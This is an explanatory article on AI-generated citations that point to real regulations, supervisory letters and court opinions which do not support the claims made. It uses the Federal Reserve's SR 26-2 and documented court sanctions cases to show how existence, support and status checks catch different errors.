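# AI citations to real regulatory documents that do not say what is claimed

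## What an unsupported citation is, and how it differs from an invented source

An unsupported citation refers to a real document that does not support the claim attached to it. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, produce both these and fabricated citations, a better-known error in which the source does not exist. Readers can catch a fabricated citation by looking up the source, but to catch an unsupported one they have to read the law, rule or letter it cites.

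In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models questions about Saudi Arabia's data protection law, including which article sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. No article of the law sets that deadline. In the official English text of the *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), Article 20 requires an organisation to notify the authority of a breach "in accordance with the Regulations" and gives no number of hours. The deadline is in a separate Implementing Regulation, in force since September 2024 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Entry into force of Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law*. In six of nine responses to questions about deadlines of this kind, the models still cited an article of the law, although their instructions let them answer that no such article existed. Nine responses are far too few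 for a reliable rate, but they illustrate the error.

Nearly everything in such an answer is right. The law and the duty to report both exist, and a company that reports within 72 hours meets the deadline, but the cited article does not support the claim. According to the wording reproduced in Cyberday's *Notification of personal data breach*, the Implementing Regulation counts the 72 hours from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach and lets it supply missing details later with reasons for the delay. A reader sent to Article 20 of the law finds none of this, and will be checking the wrong document if the regulator changes the deadline.

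### How a language model writes a reference

In training, a model fits the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. When it is asked for a source and has no documents to consult, it writes the reference as it writes any other sentence, by producing words that are likely to follow the words before them. Citations have a regular form that is easy to reproduce, but no pattern determines whether breach reporting falls under Article 20 or Article 13.

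Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate this kind of patternless fact with birthdays. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. An article number is much like a birthday in this respect, because a wrong one looks the same as a right one.

Models also rebuild references from fragments. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted citations that could not be verified by their resemblance to real publications, and only 6% had no detectable resemblance to any. The paper attributes most of the errors to distortion rather than invention. That conclusion calls for some caution, because more than half of the sample were citations to papers that probably exist but narrowly missed the matching threshold.

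Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them before the model, so that it can answer from them rather than from memory. Invented sources become rarer because the model can copy a title or number from a page that exists, but they do not disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models fabricated 3–13% of web addresses even with real search results available. The model also still has to write its own description of the document, and unsupported citations arise at that step. It may have received only an excerpt, an old version, or the statute without its regulations. Alrajeh expects retrieval to leave errors like the 72-hour one in place unless the document collection records which texts rank above others and which have changed. The experiment did not test this, because all the models in it answered from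 memory.

These errors are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers disagree on what the term covers. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general. They note that others use it for output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They also describe a distinction between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. A misstated regulation could be either kind, depending on whether its text was in the prompt. *CiteAudit* (Shi et al., 2026) uses a much narrower definition, under which a reference is hallucinated only if no scholarly record matches its essential details, so the Saudi answer would contain no hallucinations.

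### Which documents bind, and whom

Citing a document to show that a bank "must" do something makes a claim about the document's legal force as well as its content. In the United States, Congress enacts statutes, and agencies issue regulations to implement them, generally after publishing a proposal and responding to public comments. Regulations have the force of law. Guidance sets out an agency's expectations and its view of good practice, but it does not have the force of law. Supervisory letters, such as the Federal Reserve's SR letters, are a form of guidance in which a regulator tells its examiners and the firms it supervises what it expects.

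Under the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), the Board does not take enforcement action against the banks it supervises for a "violation" of guidance, and its examiners do not criticise a bank for one. Where guidance contains a numerical threshold, the Board intends the number as an example. A citation can easily misstate such a number as a limit.

Examiners may still refer to guidance for examples of sound conduct, and they may criticise a practice that could harm a bank's safety whether or not any guidance mentions it. One public-interest group objected that the rule would signal to banks that they could ignore guidance, and the Board answered that it would keep using guidance "in a robust way". Another commenter wanted banks that followed the examples in guidance to be safe from criticism, but the Board refused. A memo therefore misstates an SR letter's force if it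 cites the letter as binding or as protection from criticism.

A document's name is a poor guide to its legal force, which depends on who issued it and under what authority. *Use of supervisory guidance* (2021), as codified in the eCFR, preserves an exception for "guidelines" that a statute authorises, which can create binding obligations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is legislation by the European Parliament and Council, so it is closer to an American statute than to an agency's regulation.

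### Seven ways a citation can fail

Ansari points out in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) that a citation asserts both that the earlier work exists and that its content is what the writer claims. Either assertion can be false, and a citation to a regulatory document can also be wrong about the document's legal force or date.

- There is no such source. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist, as Maruccia (2026) reported in *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*.
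- The source is real but the details are wrong. A notice from the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on forms in bankruptcy appeals, for lawyers' professional duties. It apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B). National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) found no evidence that AI caused the slip.
- The quotation is false. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) concerns a brief that a government lawyer drafted with AI. It quoted a sentence about rights of discovery from the appeals court opinion *Dow AgroSciences*, and the sentence appears nowhere in that opinion.
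- The text does not bear out the paraphrase. The same brief claimed that *Dow AgroSciences* had affirmed a refusal to admit evidence from outside an agency's record, which it had not.
- The pinpoint, meaning the page, paragraph or article at which the support is said to be found, is wrong. The brief also cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.
- The writer presents guidance as a binding rule. An example would be the statement that SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), "requires" banks to keep an inventory of their models; the letter describes inventories as common industry practice and disclaims prescriptive requirements.
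- The writer presents a superseded document as current. A bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 as the Federal Reserve's guidance on models has been out of date since April 17, 2026, when SR 26-2 replaced it.

A citation can fail in several of these ways at once. The opinion that ends on page 295 does not contain the proposition on any page, so correcting the page number would not have fixed the citation.

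### What a support check can find

A support check compares a claim with the cited text and has four possible results, which Article 20 of the Saudi law can illustrate. The claim that an organisation must tell the authority about a breach is supported. The claim that it must do so within 72 hours is partly supported, because the article contains the duty but not the deadline. The claim that organisations must keep a register of past breaches is not addressed in the article. The claim that reporting to the authority is voluntary is contradicted, because the article uses the words "shall notify".

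Establishing that a document is silent on a claim takes the most work. One sentence can prove that the document supports the claim, but a finding of silence covers only the text the checker has read. The checker therefore has to record whether they read the cited page, the article or the whole document. If the cited passage does not support the claim but another passage does, the writer can correct the reference. If nothing in the document supports it, the writer has to find another source or remove the claim.

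None of the four results shows whether the claim is true. In *Fivehouse*, the judge noted that the brief's legal contentions were valid despite its false quotations and misstated holdings. A valid contention does not excuse an unsupported citation, because a reader who relies on the citation is relying on the source, which does not contain what the writer attributed to it.

### What an existence check lets through

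An existence check confirms only that the cited source is real and correctly identified. For academic papers, this means comparing fields, which *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) lists as title, authors, venue, year, identifiers and peripheral metadata. A distorted reference to a paper can often be detected because its fields don't match, as when the title belongs to one group of authors and the year to another. A reference to "Article 20" has no second field to compare. An existence check would catch a citation to Article 57 of the Saudi law, which has 43 articles, but would miss any wrong number from 1 to 43. Alrajeh found that the models' wrong answers tended to stay within the law's numbering, and that the most common error was to be off by one.

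A status check confirms that a document is still in force and is the right version, which the other two checks do not. The three checks detect different failures, as follows.

| Failure | Existence check | Where the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| No such source | Catches it | Existence check |
| Real source, wrong details | Catches it if number, title and date disagree; passes it if the wrong number belongs to another real provision | Existence check or support check |
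| False quotation | Passes it | Support check, by searching for the exact words |
| Paraphrase the text does not bear out | Passes it | Support check, by reading the passage |
| Wrong pinpoint | Passes it unless the page or article is out of range | Support check at the pinpoint |
| Guidance presented as binding | Passes it | Support check that covers the document's wording and its legal force |
| Superseded document presented as current | Passes it | Status check |

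In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) makes the same distinction for court filings. Database lookups can largely catch invented cases, but citations to real cases that do not support the proposition are much harder to detect. One of Verma's examples is a filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a quotation about lawyers' duty to supervise. The quotation is not in the opinion, though its sentiment fits legal principles discussed in the series of rulings to which the opinion belongs. A checker who confirmed only that the case was real and about the right subject would have missed the error.

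US courts have begun to reject that level of checking. The Ninth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, treats a brief that completely misrepresents a real authority like one that cites a nonexistent case. The judges wrote, in a passage that Steptoe quotes, that a competent lawyer must do more than confirm that citations are real and "roughly on point".

These rulings bind lawyers who file papers in court, but not a compliance officer writing an internal policy, who also has no opposing counsel to look up the references. The distinction between whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim also applies to regulatory documents, since it does not depend on anything specific to case law. A source's current status is a larger concern for regulatory documents than for court opinions. Later courts may overrule an opinion, but its text stays as issued, whereas a legislature can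 amend or repeal an article without changing the law's name. Article 32 of the Saudi law has been repealed, but the models in Alrajeh's test still supplied content for it in two of four responses.

### Other names for the same failure

Verma calls a citation to a real case that does not support the proposition a "misrepresentation". Other researchers write of "misgrounded" or "misattributed" citations. Alrajeh counts a wrong but existing article as a "fabrication", and the judge in *Fivehouse* wrote of "fictitious authority" in a brief, although the three disputed opinions it cited all exist. A published count of "fabricated" citations may therefore include many references to real documents, and comparing two such counts requires knowing what each one includes. From here on, "fabricated citation" means only a citation to a source that does not exist, and "unsupported citation" means a citation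 to a real source that does not support its claim, whatever the original term.

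## One supervisory letter compared with claims about it

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risk of financial models, is short enough for a reader to check any claim about it against the whole text. Banks use these models for tasks such as deciding on loans, valuing investments and working out how much capital they need. Regulators use the term "model risk" for the possibility that a bank could lose money because a model is wrong or because staff use it for the wrong purpose.

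The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026, together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The cover letter goes to the officer in charge of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank, with a request to pass the document on to banks in the district. It names the two older letters that SR 26-2 replaces and gives the agencies' reasons in general terms. The guidance is in a twelve-page attachment with three footnotes.

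The Federal Reserve's web page for SR 26-2 contains only the cover letter, and almost everything a writer might want to cite is in the attachment. A reader can use the page to confirm that the letter exists, check its number, title and date, and see that it replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 letter on models used to detect money laundering. But the page has nothing on how often to validate a model, on generative AI, or on what happens to a bank that departs from the guidance. Someone who checked only the page might wrongly conclude that SR 26-2 doesn't cover any of these topics.

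In the attachment, a "model" is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. "Validation" means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including how reliable it is and what its limits are.

### Five claims tested against the text

The claims in the table below were written for illustration, not taken from a language model's output. Four are wrong in ways that a knowledgeable reader could miss. The claim about combined risk is correct and serves as a control, because otherwise a checker could get a perfect score by rejecting every claim. Page numbers refer to the attachment.

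| Constructed claim | Pinpoint | Result | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 requires banks to validate every model once a year. | Page 7 | Contradicted | "vary" |
| SR 26-2 governs banks' use of generative AI. | Page 3, footnote 3 | Contradicted | "not within the scope" |
| A bank that does not comply with SR 26-2 will face supervisory criticism. | Page 2, with footnote 1 | Contradicted | "will not result in supervisory criticism" |
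| Under SR 26-2, validation must always come before a model's first use. | Page 8 | Contradicted | "generally" |
| SR 26-2 describes assessing the combined risk of a bank's models, as well as the risk of each one, as sound practice. | Page 5 | Supported | "both individually and in aggregate" |

**Annual validation.** On page 7, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that the timing and frequency of validation depend on factors including the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and the limits of the data. A bank could validate some of its models every year and be consistent with that list, but the agencies do not describe a yearly schedule for every model. A checker who only searched for the word "annual" would find no match in the letter or the attachment and might record the claim as "not addressed", whereas reading the passage on validation would show that the claim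 misstates it. Correcting the frequency alone would leave the claim wrong, because "requires" conflicts with the page 2 disclaimer of prescriptive requirements.

**Generative AI.** In footnote 3 of the attachment to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance. The footnote is attached to a sentence about spreadsheets and rule-based software, and the main text never mentions AI, so a reader who skipped the footnotes would have to guess from the definition of "model" whether a chatbot counts. The agencies leave it to each bank's own governance practices to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The principles do apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would also be wrong to claim that SR 26-2 has nothing to do with AI.

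In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' AI. This makes the claim about generative AI easy to believe. The report may well describe supervisory practice accurately, but it is not evidence of what SR 26-2 covers.

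The mistake became easier to make on November 4, 2026, when the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that the April guidance, SR 26-2, had expressly excluded those technologies. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) makes the same distinction. A statement about generative AI can therefore be accurate for Bulletin 2026-54 and false for SR 26-2, even though both concern banks, models and AI and appeared within seven months of each other. Bulletin 2026-54 would not support a claim that banks are "required" to do something either, because the OCC states that the framework creates no new requirements.

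**Supervisory criticism.** The sentence on page 2 of the Federal Reserve's attachment directly contradicts this claim. But in footnote 1 to that sentence, the agencies reserve the right to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An accurate summary needs both the sentence and the footnote, because it would also be wrong to claim that regulators cannot act against a bank over its models.

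Footnote 1 also cites the rules behind the assurance, one for each agency. The Federal Reserve's is the 2021 rule on supervisory guidance, which is binding on the Board under the text in the eCFR. In that rule, "criticism" covers more than enforcement action, since it includes formal notices called "matters requiring attention". The rule applies to the Board's guidance in general, so the same claim about another SR letter would probably be wrong even if that letter had no disclaimer. For a national bank, the right citation would be the OCC's rule, which is in a different part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

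The law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it carried the force of law, so experienced bankers may find the false claim more natural than the true one. A writer relying on that experience would be describing how supervision used to feel, but citing a letter in which the agencies disown that approach.

**Validation before use.** On page 8, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that validation "generally occurs" before a model's first use. They give an urgent business need as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is complete. In such a case, sound practice is to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them, and decide on controls such as limits on the model's use. The claim fails only because of the words "must always". The page would support a claim that validation normally comes first.

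FindKnowDo's summary, *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, makes the guidance sound stricter than it is. It states that validation "must generally occur before first use", with exceptions for urgent business needs. The agencies did not write "must", and they gave urgent need as one example of an exception. The summary also reports that the agencies "required validation" of models bought from vendors, but on page 11 of the attachment they call it "an important element" of managing model risk. The summary's opening paragraph correctly states that the guidance sets no prescriptive requirements. A careful reader could therefore notice the conflict without opening the letter, but someone who copied only the sentence about validation would not see it.

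**Combined risk.** One sentence on page 5 supports the control claim. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies then explain that models can depend on each other or share data and assumptions, so one problem can affect several at once. The claim passes partly because it matches the strength of the original wording, "sound practice". If it said that banks "must" assess combined risk, the result would drop to partly supported, although the topic would still be right.

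### Annual review under SR 11-7

The claim about annual validation resembles a provision in the older letter. In the cover letter of *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), on page 3 of 5, the Federal Reserve said that banks "should conduct a periodic review" of each model at least annually to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. Such a review is a smaller task than validating the model again.

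The attachment to that letter, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), makes the difference between annual review and full validation clearer. Page 10 repeats the sentence about annual review and adds that the outcome could "simply affirm previous validation work". It describes repeating full validation "at some fixed interval" as generally good practice but does not specify the interval. A claim that SR 11-7 required banks to validate every model annually was therefore unsupported even while the letter was in force.

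OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for community banks, records that readers had nonetheless sometimes taken the "fixed interval" to mean a year and thought the guidance required a full validation every year. Even small banks with simple operations had carried out full annual validations, or had set up in-house modelling teams in case a vendor's model failed, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC wrote that its guidance did not require annual validation and that nobody should interpret it as doing so. The bulletin gives no count of the banks affected and does not suggest that AI played a part, but it is good evidence that a misreading of bank guidance can survive for years and change what banks spend money on.

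The sentence "Federal Reserve guidance tells banks to review each model at least once a year" fairly describes the old letter, SR 11-7. A bank that put this sentence in a policy in 2015 and cited SR 11-7 had a sound citation. If the policy still contains the sentence and citation today, the letter's text still supports the sentence, but the present tense is wrong because the letter is no longer in force. Catching this error requires checking the letter's status as well as its text.

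Replacing only "SR 11-7" with "SR 26-2" makes the sentence worse, because it then cites a current document that does not support it. The closest wording in the new attachment is on page 8, where the Federal Reserve and the other agencies include "periodically reviewing relevance" among the things that benefit users of a model's output, but they specify no interval. The consultancy Patomak, in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, lists the annual review among the material that the agencies deleted. The writer could put the sentence in the past tense and keep the old citation, or write a new sentence based on the new text.

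Annual review is not the only provision that changed in this way:

- In the 2011 attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that spreadsheets used to produce estimates were "particularly prone to model risk". The 2026 definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet that applies a statistical theory might still count, so a general statement about spreadsheets now needs a qualification that it did not need before.
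- In the 2011 cover letter, the Federal Reserve wrote that banks "should maintain an inventory" of their models. The 2026 wording about common industry practice is weaker.
- The word "should" appears dozens of times in the 2011 attachment. In the 2026 attachment it appears once, in footnote 3, in a sentence about tools that the guidance does not cover. "Must" does not appear at all. Almost any claim that SR 26-2 says banks "should" do something is therefore a paraphrase that adds force.

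That last change is a useful warning sign for this letter, but it may not be for others, because supervisory letters differ in how direct they are. SR 11-7 itself is full of instructions to banks.

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), has been replaced, but copies saved before then do not show this. A January 2026 copy of its web page has a notice near the top about a June 2025 decision to drop reputational risk from bank examinations. The notice makes the page look up to date, which it was when the copy was made, but the guidance ended three months later. A language model or document collection that holds this copy has an authentic official page with no sign of that change.

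The new letter is the best evidence of the old one's status, because the new letter's cover letter names what it supersedes. The Federal Reserve also publishes a list of SR letters that omits obsolete ones. A letter's absence from that list is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a newer letter replaced the old one. The Board also omits letters that contain confidential supervisory information, and some letters lapse because circumstances change. In *Inactive Supervisory Guidance* (2022), the Federal Reserve declared a batch of letters inactive, in many cases because they were one-time announcements, had become outdated, or had been replaced by later regulations and guidance.

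### Why documents like these are easy to misreport

The Federal Reserve numbers its SR letters in sequence within each year, so SR 26-2 is the second letter of 2026 and SR 11-7 is the seventh of 2011. The numbers don't indicate that these letters concern models, so a wrong digit can point to another real letter, much as a wrong article number did in the Saudi example.

The same guidance can also have several numbers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the April guidance (Bulletin 2026-13), lists the 2011 guidance as both SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12. It also notes that the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance only in June 2017, under a third number. A memo that cites all three numbers for the period before 2017 would be wrong about the FDIC. Two memos that cite different numbers may rely on identical text, and a reader could mistake them for independent sources.

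Pinpoint citations do not always carry over between these versions. The OCC stated the exclusion of generative AI twice in the main text of its bulletin. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a web version of the attachment numbered 3-1579.242, moves the footnotes to the end. The definition of a model is near the beginning, but the footnote that excludes generative AI from it comes after the whole of the guidance. A person or program that extracts only the passage with the definition will miss the exclusion. For this document, "footnote 3" is a safer pinpoint than "page 3" because the footnote has the same number in both of the Federal Reserve's versions.

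The 2011 and 2026 attachments are both titled "Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management", and the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued both. An existence check that compared only the title and those two issuers would accept either document as the other, so it needs to compare the date too.

Much of the wording in the 2026 attachment is also nearly the same as in the 2011 guidance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if misused, and the 2026 attachment repeats the warning with only minor rewording. The passages on combined risk also match closely. Official writing of this kind has few distinctive phrases, so a sentence from the old guidance does not look out of place in a summary of the new one.

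Exact wording can still distinguish the versions, sometimes because of a misprint. The 2011 attachment refers to "real-world relationships", which the 2026 attachment misprints as "real-word relationships". Someone who searches the new letter for the correctly spelled phrase will not find it, and might conclude that a quotation is false when the writer had only corrected the typo. A failed search for the exact words is a reason to read the passage, but it does not show that the quotation is false.

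Law firms, consultancies and software vendors also publish a large amount of commentary on new guidance, and their summaries are often easier to find and read than the attachment. Many of these summaries are accurate, but others cite the right letter number and confidently misstate the letter's contents.

Data Science & Engineering Experts' *SR 26-2 / SR 11-7 AI Model Risk Gap Assessment Template* (2026), a worksheet for banks to compare their practices with the two letters, misstates how the letters are related. The Federal Reserve's cover letter says that SR 26-2 "supersedes and replaces" SR 11-7, but the template says that SR 11-7 "remains the foundational framework" and that SR 26-2 is an extension for AI and machine learning that builds on it without replacing it. The claim that SR 26-2 is specifically about AI is also poorly supported, since the attachment mentions AI only in footnote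 3. On another page, *SR 26-2 vs SR 11-7*, the same consultancy correctly reports that the new letter replaced the old one.

The worksheet then lists fifteen "requirements" drawn from the two letters. One is that a team "organizationally separate from developers" should carry out validation. On page 8 of the 2026 attachment, the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The older guidance was closer to the template. In it, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing it. But they accepted that developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically, and they wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. Neither letter contains the requirement as the template states it. The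 worksheet also lists testing for bias and disparate impact, which the 2026 attachment does not mention. A bank may have good reasons to do such testing, and other laws may call for it, but SR 26-2 is the wrong citation.

The template does include a note that it does not reproduce or replace the regulatory text. A reader who copied its list into a bank policy would keep the letter numbers but lose the note. It is not known whether a person or a language model wrote the template, so it is evidence of how commentary can misreport an SR letter, not a documented AI error.

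## Documented cases in court filings and official reports

Most documented examples of this error come from courts, where a judge who doubts a citation can compare the brief with the opinion it cites and publish the result. Nobody filed or published the five claims tested against SR 26-2.

### Leiske v. Kidd

The lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 corporate case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, had a chance to correct their errors but left some in place. The dispute was over advancement, the payment of a person's legal fees while the underlying case is still running. A magistrate ruled for the plaintiffs, the defendants objected, and on January 22 the plaintiffs filed a brief answering the objections.

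According to Vice Chancellor Will's July 1, 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants told the court on January 27 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, false quotations and invented statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer wrote to the court that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text. He admitted that he had not verified the citations before filing, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and submitted a corrected brief.

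The corrected brief no longer had quotation marks around the erroneous statements of law, but it still described the cases inaccurately. Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find, because a reader can expose a false quotation by searching the opinion for the exact words but has to read through the opinion to discover that a paraphrase has no basis in it.

The defendants wrote again, listing the remaining misstatements and similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' briefs. On January 29 the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". He accused the defendants of seeking a "litigation advantage" and complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Will rejected that complaint because the two sides have nothing to negotiate when citations are false.

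The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision of the same court, for the principle that Delaware courts recognise that "fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". A fiduciary, such as a company director, has a legal duty to act in another's interest. Will found in a footnote that this principle is absent from *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

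This citation would pass an existence check. Someone who only skims the opinion might also accept it, since both the claim and the case are about the personal finances of people who run companies. A support check would return "not addressed". The claim is about what Delaware courts recognise, so only a court's own words could support it, even though most directors may well have a financial stake in their companies.

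The order does not make entirely clear how many of the errors were of this kind. It refers to "fictitious" and "non-existent" citations without listing them all, and the lawyer maintained that every authority was real. Will compares only one citation, *Perconti*, with its source in detail.

The plaintiffs won the underlying dispute on February 2, when Will upheld the magistrate's report and left the question of the citations for later. The result alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect the brief.

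### Who had checked the Leiske citations

On July 1, Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain themselves in sworn statements, and she ruled on sanctions on November 13. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the senior partner who signed the brief had used the AI tool to draft and condense arguments. He assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the tool as Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product that the partner was testing and the firm had not approved for general use.

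Two people had the job of checking the citations, but the false statements still reached the court. In July, Will asked what instructions the paralegal received, which research databases the checkers used, whether a lawyer read the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections made it into the filed version. Neither Legal 500 nor Brinsa reports the answers, which matter because missed errors and lost corrections need different remedies.

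The court decided the matter on the sworn statements, without an evidentiary hearing. There had been some dispute about the firm's account. Krebs (2026) reported in August, in *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*, that another firm wanted to give the judge more facts about what it called inconsistencies in that account.

Will ordered the partner to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm, as Krebs (2026) also reported in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*. The firm's safeguards spared it a penalty, although they had not kept the errors out of the brief. It had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023. A policy it adopted in July 2025 required an experienced lawyer to check whatever an AI tool produced, and by January 2026 over 200 employees had taken its ethics course on AI.

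According to Legal 500, Will also did not accept in the ruling that citing real cases was enough, even if the propositions were arguably consistent with general principles of law. Once AI errors are found in a brief, the lawyer must go back to the authorities and correct the text. Removing the quotation marks would "leave a fabricated legal synthesis in place".

### A prosecutor's brief and four claims about one opinion

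*Fivehouse*, the case of the government lawyer's AI-drafted brief, allows a closer comparison because the judge printed the real passage beside the claims. The plaintiff was challenging a change to the medicines covered by a military health plan. He wanted the court to consider documents outside the administrative record, the material an agency had before it when it made its decision. The government's brief opposed this, relying partly on *Ohio Valley*, a 2009 appeals court opinion on environmental permits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found problems with all four claims below.

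| What the brief attributed to *Ohio Valley* | What the opinion contains |
|---|---|
| Review "is limited to" the record "that was before the agency" | Review is "typically limited to" the record "that was available to the agency" |
| The court rejected claims that a record was incomplete because the plaintiffs had no evidence of specific omissions | Nothing of the kind in its discussion of the record |
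| "Mere allegations" about what an agency "must have considered" do not overcome the presumption that a record is complete | Neither phrase, and no discussion of the presumption |
| Speculation that more documents "may exist" does not justify adding to the record | Neither the words nor the idea |

The first claim is the closest to its source, and its error is the easiest to miss. The brief cited the correct page, and most of the words it quoted appear there in some form, but it left out "typically". The omission matters because the passage goes on to explain that in cases under the National Environmental Policy Act, judges have generally been willing to look outside the record. The brief therefore stated the limit without qualification, although the appeals court's paragraph is about when it does not apply. The constructed claim about validation before use has the same error, since it omits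 "generally" from SR 26-2.

The lawyer did not mention AI in his first explanation. He told the court in writing that the errors were "clerical", that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and that he wanted to substitute the right document. At a hearing in March 2026, the judge took him through the errors one by one, and he then testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft. He said that when he discovered this on December 22, 2025, he panicked and used AI to catch up. He filed the brief the next day, a week before it was due. The judge did not believe this account of the circumstances and found that he had acted knowingly. Because the lawyer had already lost his job, the court limited the sanction to a public reprimand.

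In November 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers, published a summary of a matter with much the same facts. According to Brinsa, a federal prosecutor filed a document with false quotations and misstated holdings, said he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not disclose his use of AI. The office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Keckley (2026) reported in *DOJ Refers 2 AUSAs For Potential Discipline Over AI Use* that the office had referred him and another lawyer for possible discipline by the bar. The judge in *Fivehouse* had noted that the same office was investigating the lawyer before him, so the summary and the court order probably describe one incident rather than two.

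### What opponents notice and what they miss

The plaintiff in *Fivehouse*, who represented himself, caught the errors. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* describes him as a retired Air Force colonel and an attorney.

Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech's Fault* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised to a judge in 2026 after opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found inaccuracies in its submissions. Some of the inaccuracies came from AI.

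Some opposing lawyers notice few or none of the errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were false, though most of the cases were real. The lawyer had written a draft and then used ChatGPT to improve the prose, much as the partner in *Leiske* used AI to revise a text. The other side won the appeal and apparently learned of the false quotations only when the court raised them. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the winning side legal fees as part of the sanction, partly because it had not reported the problem.

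The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reviewed a motion by the company IBSpot.com and found eight instances in which a cited authority did not support the proposition, came from the wrong jurisdiction, or was misquoted. The judge began drafting an order about them but waited to see whether the opponent, Lifetime Well, would also use false citations. It did not. Lifetime Well had lawyers and an interest in finding errors in the motion, but its response flagged only one problem, a quotation missing from the cited opinion. It may have seen others and thought them not worth raising.

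Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which the plaintiffs' lawyers first noticed one nonexistent case cited in a brief. The opposing firm apologised and told the court that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the problem to one attorney. Its lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 cited cases was false. The plaintiffs' lawyers then checked the citations and found fourteen instances in which the cited cases did not support the claims made, as well as AI errors in two earlier filings. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the attorney $10,000.

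The division of work in that firm resembles the one in *Leiske*. The attorney who drafted the brief with ChatGPT said she knew other partners would review it, and they did. The lead lawyer said he did not regard reading the cases as part of his final review, so each lawyer could assume someone else had read them.

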